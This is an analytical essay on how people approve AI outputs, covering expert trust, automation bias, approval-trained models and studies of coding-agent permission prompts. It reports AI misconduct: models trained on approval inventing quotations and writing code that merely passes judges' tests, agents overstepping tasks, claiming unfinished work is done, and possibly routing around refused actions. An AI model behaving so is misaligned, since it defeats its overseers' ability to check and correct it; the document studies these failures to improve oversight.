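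Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls Yudkowsky's claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In research and development, he writes, "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He says that he mostly states his disagreements without argument, so this is an appeal to experience, though one that many researchers would recognise. Designing, running and writing up an experiment usually takes much longer than finding a serious problem in someone else's.

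Christiano also disagrees that any single act needs to be pivotal. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as alignment research and convincing demonstrations of the risk, and people could test many of these separately. He also thinks it very unclear whether AI systems will understand many things that people don't, or will know roughly the same things and think faster. If they are mainly faster, approvers will struggle more with the amount of work to review than with missing knowledge, and the amount is easier to handle because more people can share the reading.

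But Christiano concedes that for some of the highest-level questions, people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning instead of feedback. People usually solve technical problems by trying things and fixing what fails, but he expects companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. His confidence in checking therefore applies best to research results that somebody can reproduce or test, and much less to a final judgement that a powerful system is safe to use.

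The evidence from research also has a selection problem. Scientists and companies prefer to work on questions whose answers they can recognise, and to delegate work they can judge. Experience with that work may make checking look easier than it generally is.

Wentworth uses consumer goods to argue for the pessimistic side. He expects that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it deeply, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed but would have paid to fix. Since buyers don't notice such flaws, manufacturers have little reason to remove them. He expects the same problem when people delegate alignment research to AI, even if the AI doesn't deceive them, because they don't fully understand what they want or what to look for.

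Wentworth gives little evidence for how common such defects are, and his best-known example, the portable air conditioner with a single hose, turned out to be complicated. He and Christiano had disagreed about these machines, which push hot air out of the window and so draw warm outside air into the house. A second hose is supposed to prevent this. In *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion*, Wentworth reports that the second hose improved performance by much less than either of them had predicted, and that his main measurement mostly failed to capture what he had intended. He considers a further analysis more accurate, but tells readers to be suspicious of it because he hadn't planned it in advance. The test is poor evidence that buyers overlook terrible products, but somewhat better evidence that checking is hard, since a motivated person with the machine at home couldn't settle the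 matter with the test he had planned.

Another commenter on Wentworth's post objects that almost any product would show room for improvement if someone spent enough time on it, so the useful question is how long that takes. When this commenter learns more about popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't appreciated. And a buyer can be better off with an imperfect refrigerator than with one he tried to build himself.

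Christiano and Wentworth are partly answering different questions, so both could be right. Christiano compares checking with producing, while Wentworth asks whether buyers check well enough to notice what matters to them. If a plan would take experts 10,000 hours to produce and 1,000 hours to check, checking is ten times easier, but an approver with a free afternoon still can't do it. The approval step is useful only if she can catch a useful share of the problems in the time she has. It doesn't help her that experts would have needed longer to produce the plan, particularly if the AI produced it in ten minutes.

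Counting the policies after a trial run of the manager's plan would have been easy, and it is the kind of check that makes Christiano optimistic. But the manager didn't ask for the count because she didn't know that policies could disappear, which is the kind of problem Wentworth worries about. Yudkowsky's argument hardly applies to her case, since people understand databases well and the engineers could have tested the whole plan before using it.

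### Replies from 2025 and 2026

More recent work tends to divide research by how people can evaluate it. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes three kinds. In "number-go-up" work, people mainly look at whether a clear measurement improved. In "normal science", in which he includes mathematics, they can ask whether a hypothesis fits the data or a calculation is right. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy and forecasts of the distant future, experiments and formal methods don't help much, so people mainly have to think about it. He thinks humanity has a much weaker record of reaching agreement in such fields than in the other two kinds.

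Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about alignment research that people can test by experiment, and expects that AI systems doing a great deal of it could help people learn to evaluate conceptual alignment research. But he doubts that help from AI can make up for every lack of expertise. He finds it hard to imagine such help enabling average workers from an online task marketplace to evaluate new research in string theory.

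Bowkis and colleagues are less confident that the experimental part is easy to check. An AI agent that tests another system for dangerous behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to interpret what happens, so the task is less crisp than it looks. A reviewer could confirm that the code ran and the numbers are right, yet miss a decision that makes the result worthless. The agent might, for example, put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file that the tested system can read. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

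They also argue that experience with human research may be a poor guide to AI research, because developers train AI systems on human approval, which removes the errors reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Suppose a system makes 100 errors, of which 50 are easy to notice and 50 are hard. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones, or 50 in all. If training then removes each kind at the rate reviewers catch it, 5 easy errors and 45 hard ones remain. The same reviewers now catch only 9 of these 50, or 18 per cent. The system makes half as many errors as before, but the number that get past the reviewers has fallen only from 50 to 41. These figures are invented, and real training is less tidy, but the reviewers' catch rate can fall like this without any dishonesty or loss of skill.

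Scientists have often accepted wrong ideas and corrected them later. As Bowkis and colleagues recount, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon it. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. It could fail altogether if people wrongly approve a dangerous AI system and the first clear sign of the mistake is a catastrophe. This is close to the exception Christiano accepted in 2022.

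Their paper is an argument and doesn't measure how often reviewers fail, but it suggests ways to find out. Researchers could ask non-experts to judge work that experts can judge reliably, then measure how much different kinds of help improve the non-experts' verdicts. They could also use finished research projects whose correct answers are available but came too late to be in a model's training data.

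## What people rely on when they cannot judge the content

The manager who approved the migration plan couldn't judge page 87, but she knew that the summary was clear, the system had written plans for the company before, and nobody in engineering had objected. People rely on signs like these whenever they take a doctor's advice or board an aeroplane, usually with good reason. An AI system can show the same signs for different reasons, so they may be weaker evidence that its work is good.

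### Trusting without understanding

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it. For example, he believes that smoking causes lung cancer. He doesn't have the evidence himself, but he has good reason to believe that other people have good reasons for believing it. He thinks this is enough, because someone who insisted on judging everything for himself would end up with crude, untested beliefs about most things.

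Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

Hardwig concludes that a layperson may raise objections but should let the expert decide whether they are good ones, even if they still seem good to her. This is awkward for anyone who designs approval steps. If the manager blocks a sound plan over a worry that any database engineer could have settled, she only raises another false alarm. On Hardwig's view, she should take the worry to an engineer. His argument covers only claims for which there is evidence, so it doesn't require her to defer about what the company wants from its Saturdays.

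Hardwig also requires the chain of trust to end with somebody who has the evidence. Suppose the engineers start work because the manager approved the plan, and she approved it because no engineer objected. Each of them has a reason to trust someone else, but none of them has tested the date conversion. The AI may not have tested it either, since it can describe a conversion it has never run. So the manager needs reason to believe both that the AI knows about databases in general and that it examined this particular one.

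Hardwig holds that the layperson's reasons are not evidence for the claim itself, because the case for the claim gets no stronger when she learns that an expert has made it. Almassi rejects this part of his account in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*. If evidence is anything that should change a person's confidence, Almassi seems to be right, since a reliable expert is more likely to assert a claim when it is true. But Hardwig's point holds for someone who already has all the expert's evidence and can assess it, because the expert's word then adds little. In the same way, the manager's approval added nothing for a board member who had read the same summary.

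### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman thinks laypeople can sometimes do better than trust an expert blindly. He asks how they could choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence they could use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, and past success. The manager had only one adviser, but she could use the same evidence to decide how much to trust it.

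Goldman divides the statements in an argument into esoteric ones, which only people in the field can check, and exoteric ones, which a layperson can check too. Most of the important statements about a database migration are esoteric. But a layperson can still learn something from how experts debate. If one expert answers all of her rival's objections and the rival answers none of hers, the first expert probably knows more. Goldman is warier of quick and smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing more.

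Both signs are weaker when the reply comes from a language model. The model can answer almost any objection fluently within seconds, whether or not the objection is fatal, so the manager learns little from the mere fact that it replied. She learns more if the reply includes a claim that a non-expert can check by counting, such as the number of policies before and after the move.

Agreement among experts is the kind of evidence that Goldman analyses mathematically. Suppose X and Y both believe a claim H. Their agreement multiplies the odds that H is true by:

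[P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

The first factor is what a layperson learns from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. If Y blindly follows X, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing if Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time whether X is right or wrong, because the factor is still 1. Y's agreement helps only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

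When a company asks a second AI model to review the first one's plan, the log may show two approvals even though the second adds little evidence that the plan is sound. Suppose each model approves 95 per cent of sound plans and 30 per cent of flawed ones. If they err independently, approval from both multiplies the odds that a plan is sound by about 10. If instead the second model approves 80 per cent of the flawed plans that the first one approved, because both learned from much the same text, the multiplier is only about 3.8, compared with 3.2 for one model alone.

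These rates are invented, but real models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random on four-option questions, they would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Multiple-choice tests are very different from migration plans, but the result is a reason not to treat models from two companies as two independent experts.

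Goldman describes two ways a second expert's opinion can be useful. The second expert can reach the conclusion by a separate route, such as an independent experiment, or can examine the first expert's reasons and look for objections the first expert never considered. A second model that runs a proposed migration on a copy of the database is taking a separate route. If it only reads the plan and finds it reasonable, it may be repeating the first model's mistake.

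Goldman treats credentials as a special case of agreement, because a degree shows that established experts were satisfied with the candidate. Scores on exams and benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, play a similar role for AI systems. But exams work for people partly because human abilities tend to occur together. Somebody who can answer hard questions about database theory has usually worked with databases enough to know that dates are often missing. An AI system may answer the same questions well but fail to account for missing dates. Its score also applies only to the version tested, which the developer may replace a few months later.

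To show that interests matter, Goldman cites a study of research reports on new cancer drugs. Reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for those funded by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole difference, because companies may also have chosen to study more promising drugs. An AI system isn't paid when the manager says yes, but its developer earns money if customers are satisfied, and may have trained the system on outputs that people approved. That training could bias its summaries much as a fee might bias an expert's report. Goldman adds that a bias is hardest to detect when a whole field shares it, since the other experts then confirm the biased view. If most developers train on people's ratings, asking a rival's model won't remove the bias.

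### A record of easier successes

Goldman thinks that a track record may be a layperson's best evidence of expertise. Most people can't predict an eclipse, but anyone standing outside on the day can see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. If she keeps being right, they can conclude that she knows something they don't, without learning any astronomy. Similarly, few people know why their air conditioning has failed, but they can tell whether the technician got it going again. Because there are so many possible repairs, he is unlikely to have found the right one by luck.

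The manager might have evidence of this kind if the AI had already migrated other databases. Suppose it has done 200 migrations without a known failure. If the next one is similar, she can be fairly confident that the chance of failure is below 1.5 per cent, because with a higher failure rate there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of 200 successes in a row. But if only ten of the 200 involved old records with missing dates, like hers, the other 190 are good evidence only about a different kind of migration. By the same standard, ten successes rule out only failure rates above about 26 per cent.

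Companies tend to give a new AI system small jobs first and harder ones after it succeeds, so each promotion relies on success at easier work. This is also how people get promoted, and it often works reasonably well, but colleagues usually have some idea of which of a person's skills carry over to the harder job, and they may not have this for an AI system.

A record "without a known failure" may also include failures that nobody noticed. Anyone who looks at the sky can see the astronomer's mistakes, but a migration that silently drops policies may count as a success for years. A record is only as good as the checks on past results, and if those checks were approvals by managers who couldn't judge the plans, the record is mostly evidence that managers approved them.

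Goldman accepts that laypeople can extend their trust in proven experts to the people those experts trained, since teachers pass on knowledge and methods. A manager might extend trust from one version of an AI system to the next in the same way. This is a reasonable starting point, but a new version can improve on most tasks and get worse on a few, and the manager would have no way of knowing whether her task is one that got worse.

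### What people follow in experiments

People often rely on cruder signs than the ones Goldman lists as justified. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a chatbot's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. They also report that programmers who oversee coding agents use shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes.

In *The nonsense math effect*, Kimmo Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees the abstracts of two published papers, one in evolutionary anthropology and one in sociology, and asked them to rate the quality of the research. He had added a sentence with an equation to one of the abstracts. The sentence came from an unrelated paper and made no sense there. The abstract with the equation tended to get higher ratings, but Eriksson didn't find this effect among people with degrees in mathematics,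 science, technology or medicine.

The other participants were probably following a rule that usually works, since researchers who put equations in a paper have normally had to learn some mathematics, and their colleagues may have checked it. The rule fails when someone can add an equation without doing the work behind it, as Eriksson did and as any language model can. The experiment was small and used abstracts instead of whole papers, and the raters had nothing at stake. Still, it is a fairly clean example of incapacity, because the equation apparently didn't impress the people who could tell it was out of place.

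In other experiments, people followed a machine even though they could have seen that it was wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a flight task similar to the one in Skitka's study of pairs, and half of them had the automated aid. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those who watched the gauges without an aid. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

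The aid led to two kinds of error. Students who had it stopped looking for events it might miss, which is inattention. Students also followed instructions that the gauges contradicted. They may never have looked at the gauges, which would also be inattention, or they may have seen the contrary evidence and sided with the machine, which is a kind of automation bias. The error rates don't separate these two explanations. As a less formal example, *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, in The Straits Times, mentions an experiment at Volvo where almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

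Professional training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored 73 per cent on average, while those given error-free advice scored 85 per cent.

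The comparison group had correct advice, so some of this difference may reflect help that the other group didn't get, rather than harm compared with having no advice. Advice that is wrong half the time is also much worse than physicians would normally encounter, which could have made them more suspicious than usual or caused more errors in total. The trial does show that doctors who had the relevant training, and had just learned about the limits of these systems, still didn't filter out all the bad advice.

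### Cognitive surrender

The most direct recent evidence comes from three experiments by Wharton researchers Shaw and Nave (2026). Their paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberate reasoning. In the experiments, 1,372 people took an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

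In a study by Wharton researchers, participants could consult an AI that was set up to give some wrong answers. According to Winsome Marketing, a marketing firm that summarised the study, their accuracy was 25 percentage points above the baseline when the AI was right and 15 points below it when the AI was wrong. The Next Web reports in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* that people accepted 93 per cent of the AI's correct answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones.

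As approvers, these people had a catch rate of 20 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent, so their acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was wrong by 0.80/0.93, or about 0.86. This is close to the 0.89 calculated from Anthropic's figures for dangerous commands, but the tasks have almost nothing in common, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

The puzzles are short, and checking a proposed answer takes only simple arithmetic. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the two together cost $1.20. So most of the failures are probably due to inattention, and making people more attentive would not solve the manager's problem. Accepting the answers wasn't necessarily foolish, either. Someone who has found a chatbot reliable on simple puzzles may sensibly decide not to redo its arithmetic, and in ordinary life this would save time and let few errors through. But an approver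 is there to catch the machine's errors, and someone who follows this policy will approve most of them.

People who cannot tell whether an output is good could say so, and someone could then find a better judge. AI advice seems to make them less likely to admit it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) finds this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate. If the same thing happens at work, an approval step could hide the approver's inability to judge the output, which would have been visible without the AI.

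### Who can pick out good advice

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, an older field experiment, suggests that the benefit of AI advice depends on who receives it. Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya access to a WhatsApp assistant that used GPT-4, a model from 2023. They found no clear average effect on revenues or profits compared with a control group.

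Within that average, owners whose businesses were already doing well did about 15 per cent better with the assistant, and owners whose businesses were doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice. Otis and colleagues attribute the difference to which advice the owners chose and how they carried it out.

Each owner was in effect approving the assistant's suggestions, with nobody else to check them. A struggling shopkeeper might follow a suggestion to cut prices and lose money on every sale, while a more experienced one would skip it and try the next. If this happened, the owners who most needed advice were the least able to judge it. But stronger businesses may also have had more cash or more loyal customers, which would make almost any advice easier to carry out. The result comes from splitting the sample, so it is less certain than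 the overall comparison. Current models may give weaker businesses fewer harmful suggestions, but their advice could also be harder to assess.

### When people trust advice too little

People don't always follow machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including some mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it do better than the person.

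Advice from people often meets the same resistance. In a typical judge–advisor study, a participant estimates something, such as the year of a historical event, then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final answer. Researchers measure how far she moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first estimates 1800, hears an adviser say 1850 and settles on 1815, the weight she gives the advice is 15/50, or 0.3. People often move only 20 to 40 per cent of the way toward the advice. If the adviser is as accurate as the participant and their errors are independent, she should on average move half of the way. If the adviser's typical error is instead half as large as hers, she should move 80 per cent of the way. Moving only 30 per cent would then make her average squared error about two and a half times the minimum.

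*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. So the evidence doesn't support a general tendency to trust machines too much or too little.

The experiments might conflict partly because participants in a judge–advisor study commit to their own estimate before they see the advice, and then have something to defend. An approver usually sees the AI's output first. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own, and suggest having reviewers record a view in advance. That could help the database engineer, but the manager has no initial view on how to convert policy dates,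 so she has nothing to record.

The other difference is which of the machine's errors people see. Participants in the study by Dietvorst and colleagues saw the right answers, so they could count the model's errors. The manager sees only some of the errors, and not necessarily the serious ones. A misspelt name in the summary might make her distrust a good plan, while the missing policies leave her confidence unchanged.

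Distrust protects a company only if people distrust mainly the bad outputs. An approver who can't tell good plans from bad ones may look stricter by rejecting more of both, but their choices are still no better than a coin toss. Campaigns that tell staff to be sceptical of AI could easily have this effect.

### Training on approval

A sign such as a clear summary is useful if good plans have clear summaries more often than bad plans do. Suppose 90 per cent of sound plans and 40 per cent of flawed ones have a clear summary, and a manager who can't evaluate the plans approves those with clear summaries. The odds that an approved plan is flawed are then 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, times the odds for all plans.

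Suppose the developer trains the AI to get more approvals. The easiest way to do so may be to write every summary clearly. After training, 99 per cent of sound plans and 95 per cent of flawed ones have clear summaries, so the multiplier is about 0.96. If one plan in ten is flawed, the approval rate has risen from 85 to almost 99 per cent, although the plans are no better and the manager is applying the same rule just as carefully.

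Many developers use a form of such training called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a separate reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer then trains the original model to get high scores from the reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing. It used two small models, now well out of date. One answered questions about long stories by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote short programs.

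The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. The judges had 3 minutes for an answer and 10 for a program, and earned more if they were right. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after the model was trained with RLHF, depending on the setting, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. On story questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers the judges caught fell from 59 to 35 per cent with one reward model and from 53 to 30 per cent with another. With the first reward model, the judges were wrong about 58.5 per cent of all answers after training, compared with the 50 per cent expected from tossing a coin.

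Wen and colleagues also looked at how the trained models misled people. The question-answering model cherry-picked or invented quotations from the story to support its wrong answers. The programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests judges tended to write, and its code became harder to read. It was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because the judges wrote only about 2.4 simple tests per program.

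The 3-minute limit makes the judges look worse than they might be at work. The stories average about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read, so the judges had to rely largely on the model's argument. This is an unfair test of human reading, but the manager with 140 pages is in a similar position.

### A failed replication

A more serious objection concerns the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the story-answering model had seen only a short first part of each story. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, that part didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward model hadn't seen the story at all, so it couldn't have rewarded the other model for being right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training,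 the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, for about 98 per cent of the questions.

Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setup for one of the three settings. They gave both models the whole story, which required a newer model that could take in longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent, and they saw no sign that the model was gaining reward at the expense of correct answers.

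The repair leaves some questions open. When the researchers cut the stories short again but kept the newer model and the other changes, the model learned very little, though its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. So the missing text can't fully explain the original result, although elsewhere in the same article they attribute it entirely to missing information. They also didn't repeat the experiment with human judges or retrain the programming model, whose problem descriptions the code had cut off in roughly a third of cases.

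In a reply printed with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend their claim, arguing that cutting off long texts is common in training, particularly at companies with less computing power, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice. The omission matters because Wen and colleagues had presented their setup as ordinary practice, and their results don't establish how often ordinary training makes models misleading.

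Neither side denies that training on approval can reward the wrong thing. Chandna and colleagues consider this clearly true in theory and say it has happened in products trained on feedback from their users. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Users complained within days, but flattery is much easier to notice than a faulty date conversion.

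The dispute also suggests that the danger is greatest when the judge cannot check an argument against its source. A reward model that had the whole story could favour true answers, and training then improved the answers. The reward model in the original setup had only a question, two possible answers and an argument. A developer who trained a planning system on the manager's approvals would be using a judge in much the same position, because the manager had the AI's summary and no independent knowledge of the database.

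## Approving code and the actions of coding agents

Much of the evidence about approving AI work comes from programming, where people approve it many times a day and their tools record what they click. Programmers may be approving a plan, a single action or finished code. For example, an agent asked to speed up a slow search page might first propose a plan, such as storing recent results so that the site doesn't have to compute them again. While it works, it might ask permission for single actions, such as running a command that deletes temporary files. At the end it submits finished code, usually as a pull request, which is a bundle of changes that the programmer can merge into the product.

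To approve an action, the approver has to predict within seconds what a command will do to the computer and everything connected to it. To approve a plan, she mainly has to decide whether it is what she wants. Finished code already exists, so she can take her time reviewing it. But some actions leave no trace in the code, so a pull request can look perfect even if a command deleted the wrong folder.

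### Single actions

The 13.6 per cent catch rate used in the earlier calculations comes from an experiment on single actions. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers believed was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about their answers to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

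Only 143 testers rejected the command, or 13.6 per cent, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Anthropic's automated reviewer, auto mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Requiring approval from both would have raised this only to 89.6 per cent, because the testers caught few of the commands that auto mode missed.

The catch rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like inattention, since people don't forget what a command does during a session. The early failures are harder to explain, because more than four in five testers approved the command before the prompts could have tired them much. Some may not have understood it, and others may not have cared, since the projects weren't their own. Showing similar testers the same commands one at a time and asking whether each is dangerous would help to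 separate these explanations.

Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. Someone who clicks through prompts without reading them will reach the fiftieth sooner, so careless testers may have been more common in the late group. This could explain part of the drop, although it would be surprising if it explained all of it.

Anthropic published the study to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code, so it had a reason to want this result. It compared auto mode with the way people typically click through prompts, which is an easy standard to beat, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic reported a weaker result in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The automated reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond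 what the user wanted, and Anthropic warned that auto mode does not replace careful human review.

The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These sessions are closer to ordinary work than the experiment, but users chose their own mode, possibly to suit the job, and an AI model graded the harm.

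Approval fatigue probably explains part of the 97 per cent approval rate in ordinary use, which Anthropic had put at 93 per cent in the earlier article. These figures leave out the commands that users are never asked to approve. By June 2026 about half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Switching the prompts off has the advantage of making the lack of review visible in the settings, whereas approving commands by reflex leaves a log that suggests somebody reviewed them.

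### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Developers who carefully review the code their agents write may be little more careful than others about approving the agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61 per cent also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

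These developers have the skill to judge a command, so the finding mostly shows inattention, which is sometimes sensible, as when a command is familiar and harmless. They were more careful with sensitive data. Only 21 per cent often let an agent read passwords or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36 per cent who often let it use the internet or connected services without such review. Those who inspected diffs, which show the changed lines of code next to the old ones, were also more careful about several risky kinds of action. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff may help by giving people something concrete to check, which a permission prompt usually doesn't.

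In the survey, 70 per cent of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. Heavy users probably hear about more incidents and see more prompts, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. The answers are self-reported and a survey can't show causation, but the results give little support to the idea that warning approvers about past accidents will make them read the prompts.

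Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked people how they handle permission requests, in 18 interviews and a survey of 115 practitioners. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 48 per cent said that they read requests carefully, 34 per cent that they skimmed them, and 21 per cent that they approved by default. A third said that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading everything would defeat the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another described having three hours to deliver a piece of work and deciding not to read any of it.

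Others described something closer to being unable to check the agents' work. An agent can start other agents to work on parts of a task, and one interviewee said it was impossible to see what these were doing or what instructions they had. About 63 per cent of the survey respondents doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Reading the approval prompt more carefully wouldn't settle such doubts, because it doesn't contain the information the approver needs.

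Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised an agent's actions over a simulated day. Participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the task. The result is useful because it doesn't come from a company that sells an alternative to human approval.

Rejecting an action can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests while an agent was fixing a bug. The agent eventually stopped requesting approval and switched to another method, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it respected the refusals. An agent denied access to a password file might look for the same password elsewhere. In such cases, a rejection prevents a loss only if the agent correctly identifies what the person objected to. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach.

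### Why people reject more plans

Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, 13 times the rate for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users look at plans more closely. That is plausible, since a plan is written in ordinary language and comes at a natural pause in the work, while requests to approve single commands may interrupt the user repeatedly.

People can reject a plan without finding an error in it. A programmer might turn down a technically sound proposal to store recent search results because the results must always be up to date, which she forgot to mention, or because she would rather pay for a faster server. She would be right to reject a plan that doesn't match her wishes, but her rejection is little evidence that she would notice a fault in the database code.

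Suppose that 35 of every 100 plans miss what the user wants and another 5 contain a technical flaw. A user who rejects the 35 unwanted plans, and 4 sound ones by mistake, has rejected 39 per cent of the plans without catching any of the technical flaws.

Developers' reasons for interrupting their agents are consistent with this. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 51 per cent because it was changing more than they had asked for, and only 34 per cent because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. These answers cover interruptions in general, not rejected plans specifically. Nobody seems to have sorted the rejected plans in Anthropic's data by reason, so the share that contained real errors is unknown.

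*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, describes four ways developers oversee agents. They set limits in advance, plan with the agent, watch it while it works, and review the result afterwards. Developers plan with the agent to agree on what the task requires, because agents that work entirely alone often fill gaps in their instructions badly. A developer can do this planning well even if she couldn't write the code herself.

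Approving an agent's plan becomes risky when the approval replaces later checks. The agent can depart from a good plan, or follow it and still write faulty code. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 41 per cent of developers said they often saw agents report a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

### Twice as many pull requests

Finished code gives the approver the most information, but also the most to read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study uses records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

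| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09. The company also had more active developers, so the total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

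The table makes the reviewers look lazier than they were. If 21 per cent of 3.1 times as many pull requests received a written comment, people commented on about two-thirds more of them than before. A typical reviewer wrote comments on about three a month throughout the period, but silently approved twice as many. The number of pull requests that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. These reviewers could judge the code, so by the definitions used here the problem is inattention, but telling them to concentrate wouldn't give them more hours. (Some silent approvals may also have followed a careful reading, since good code doesn't need a comment.)

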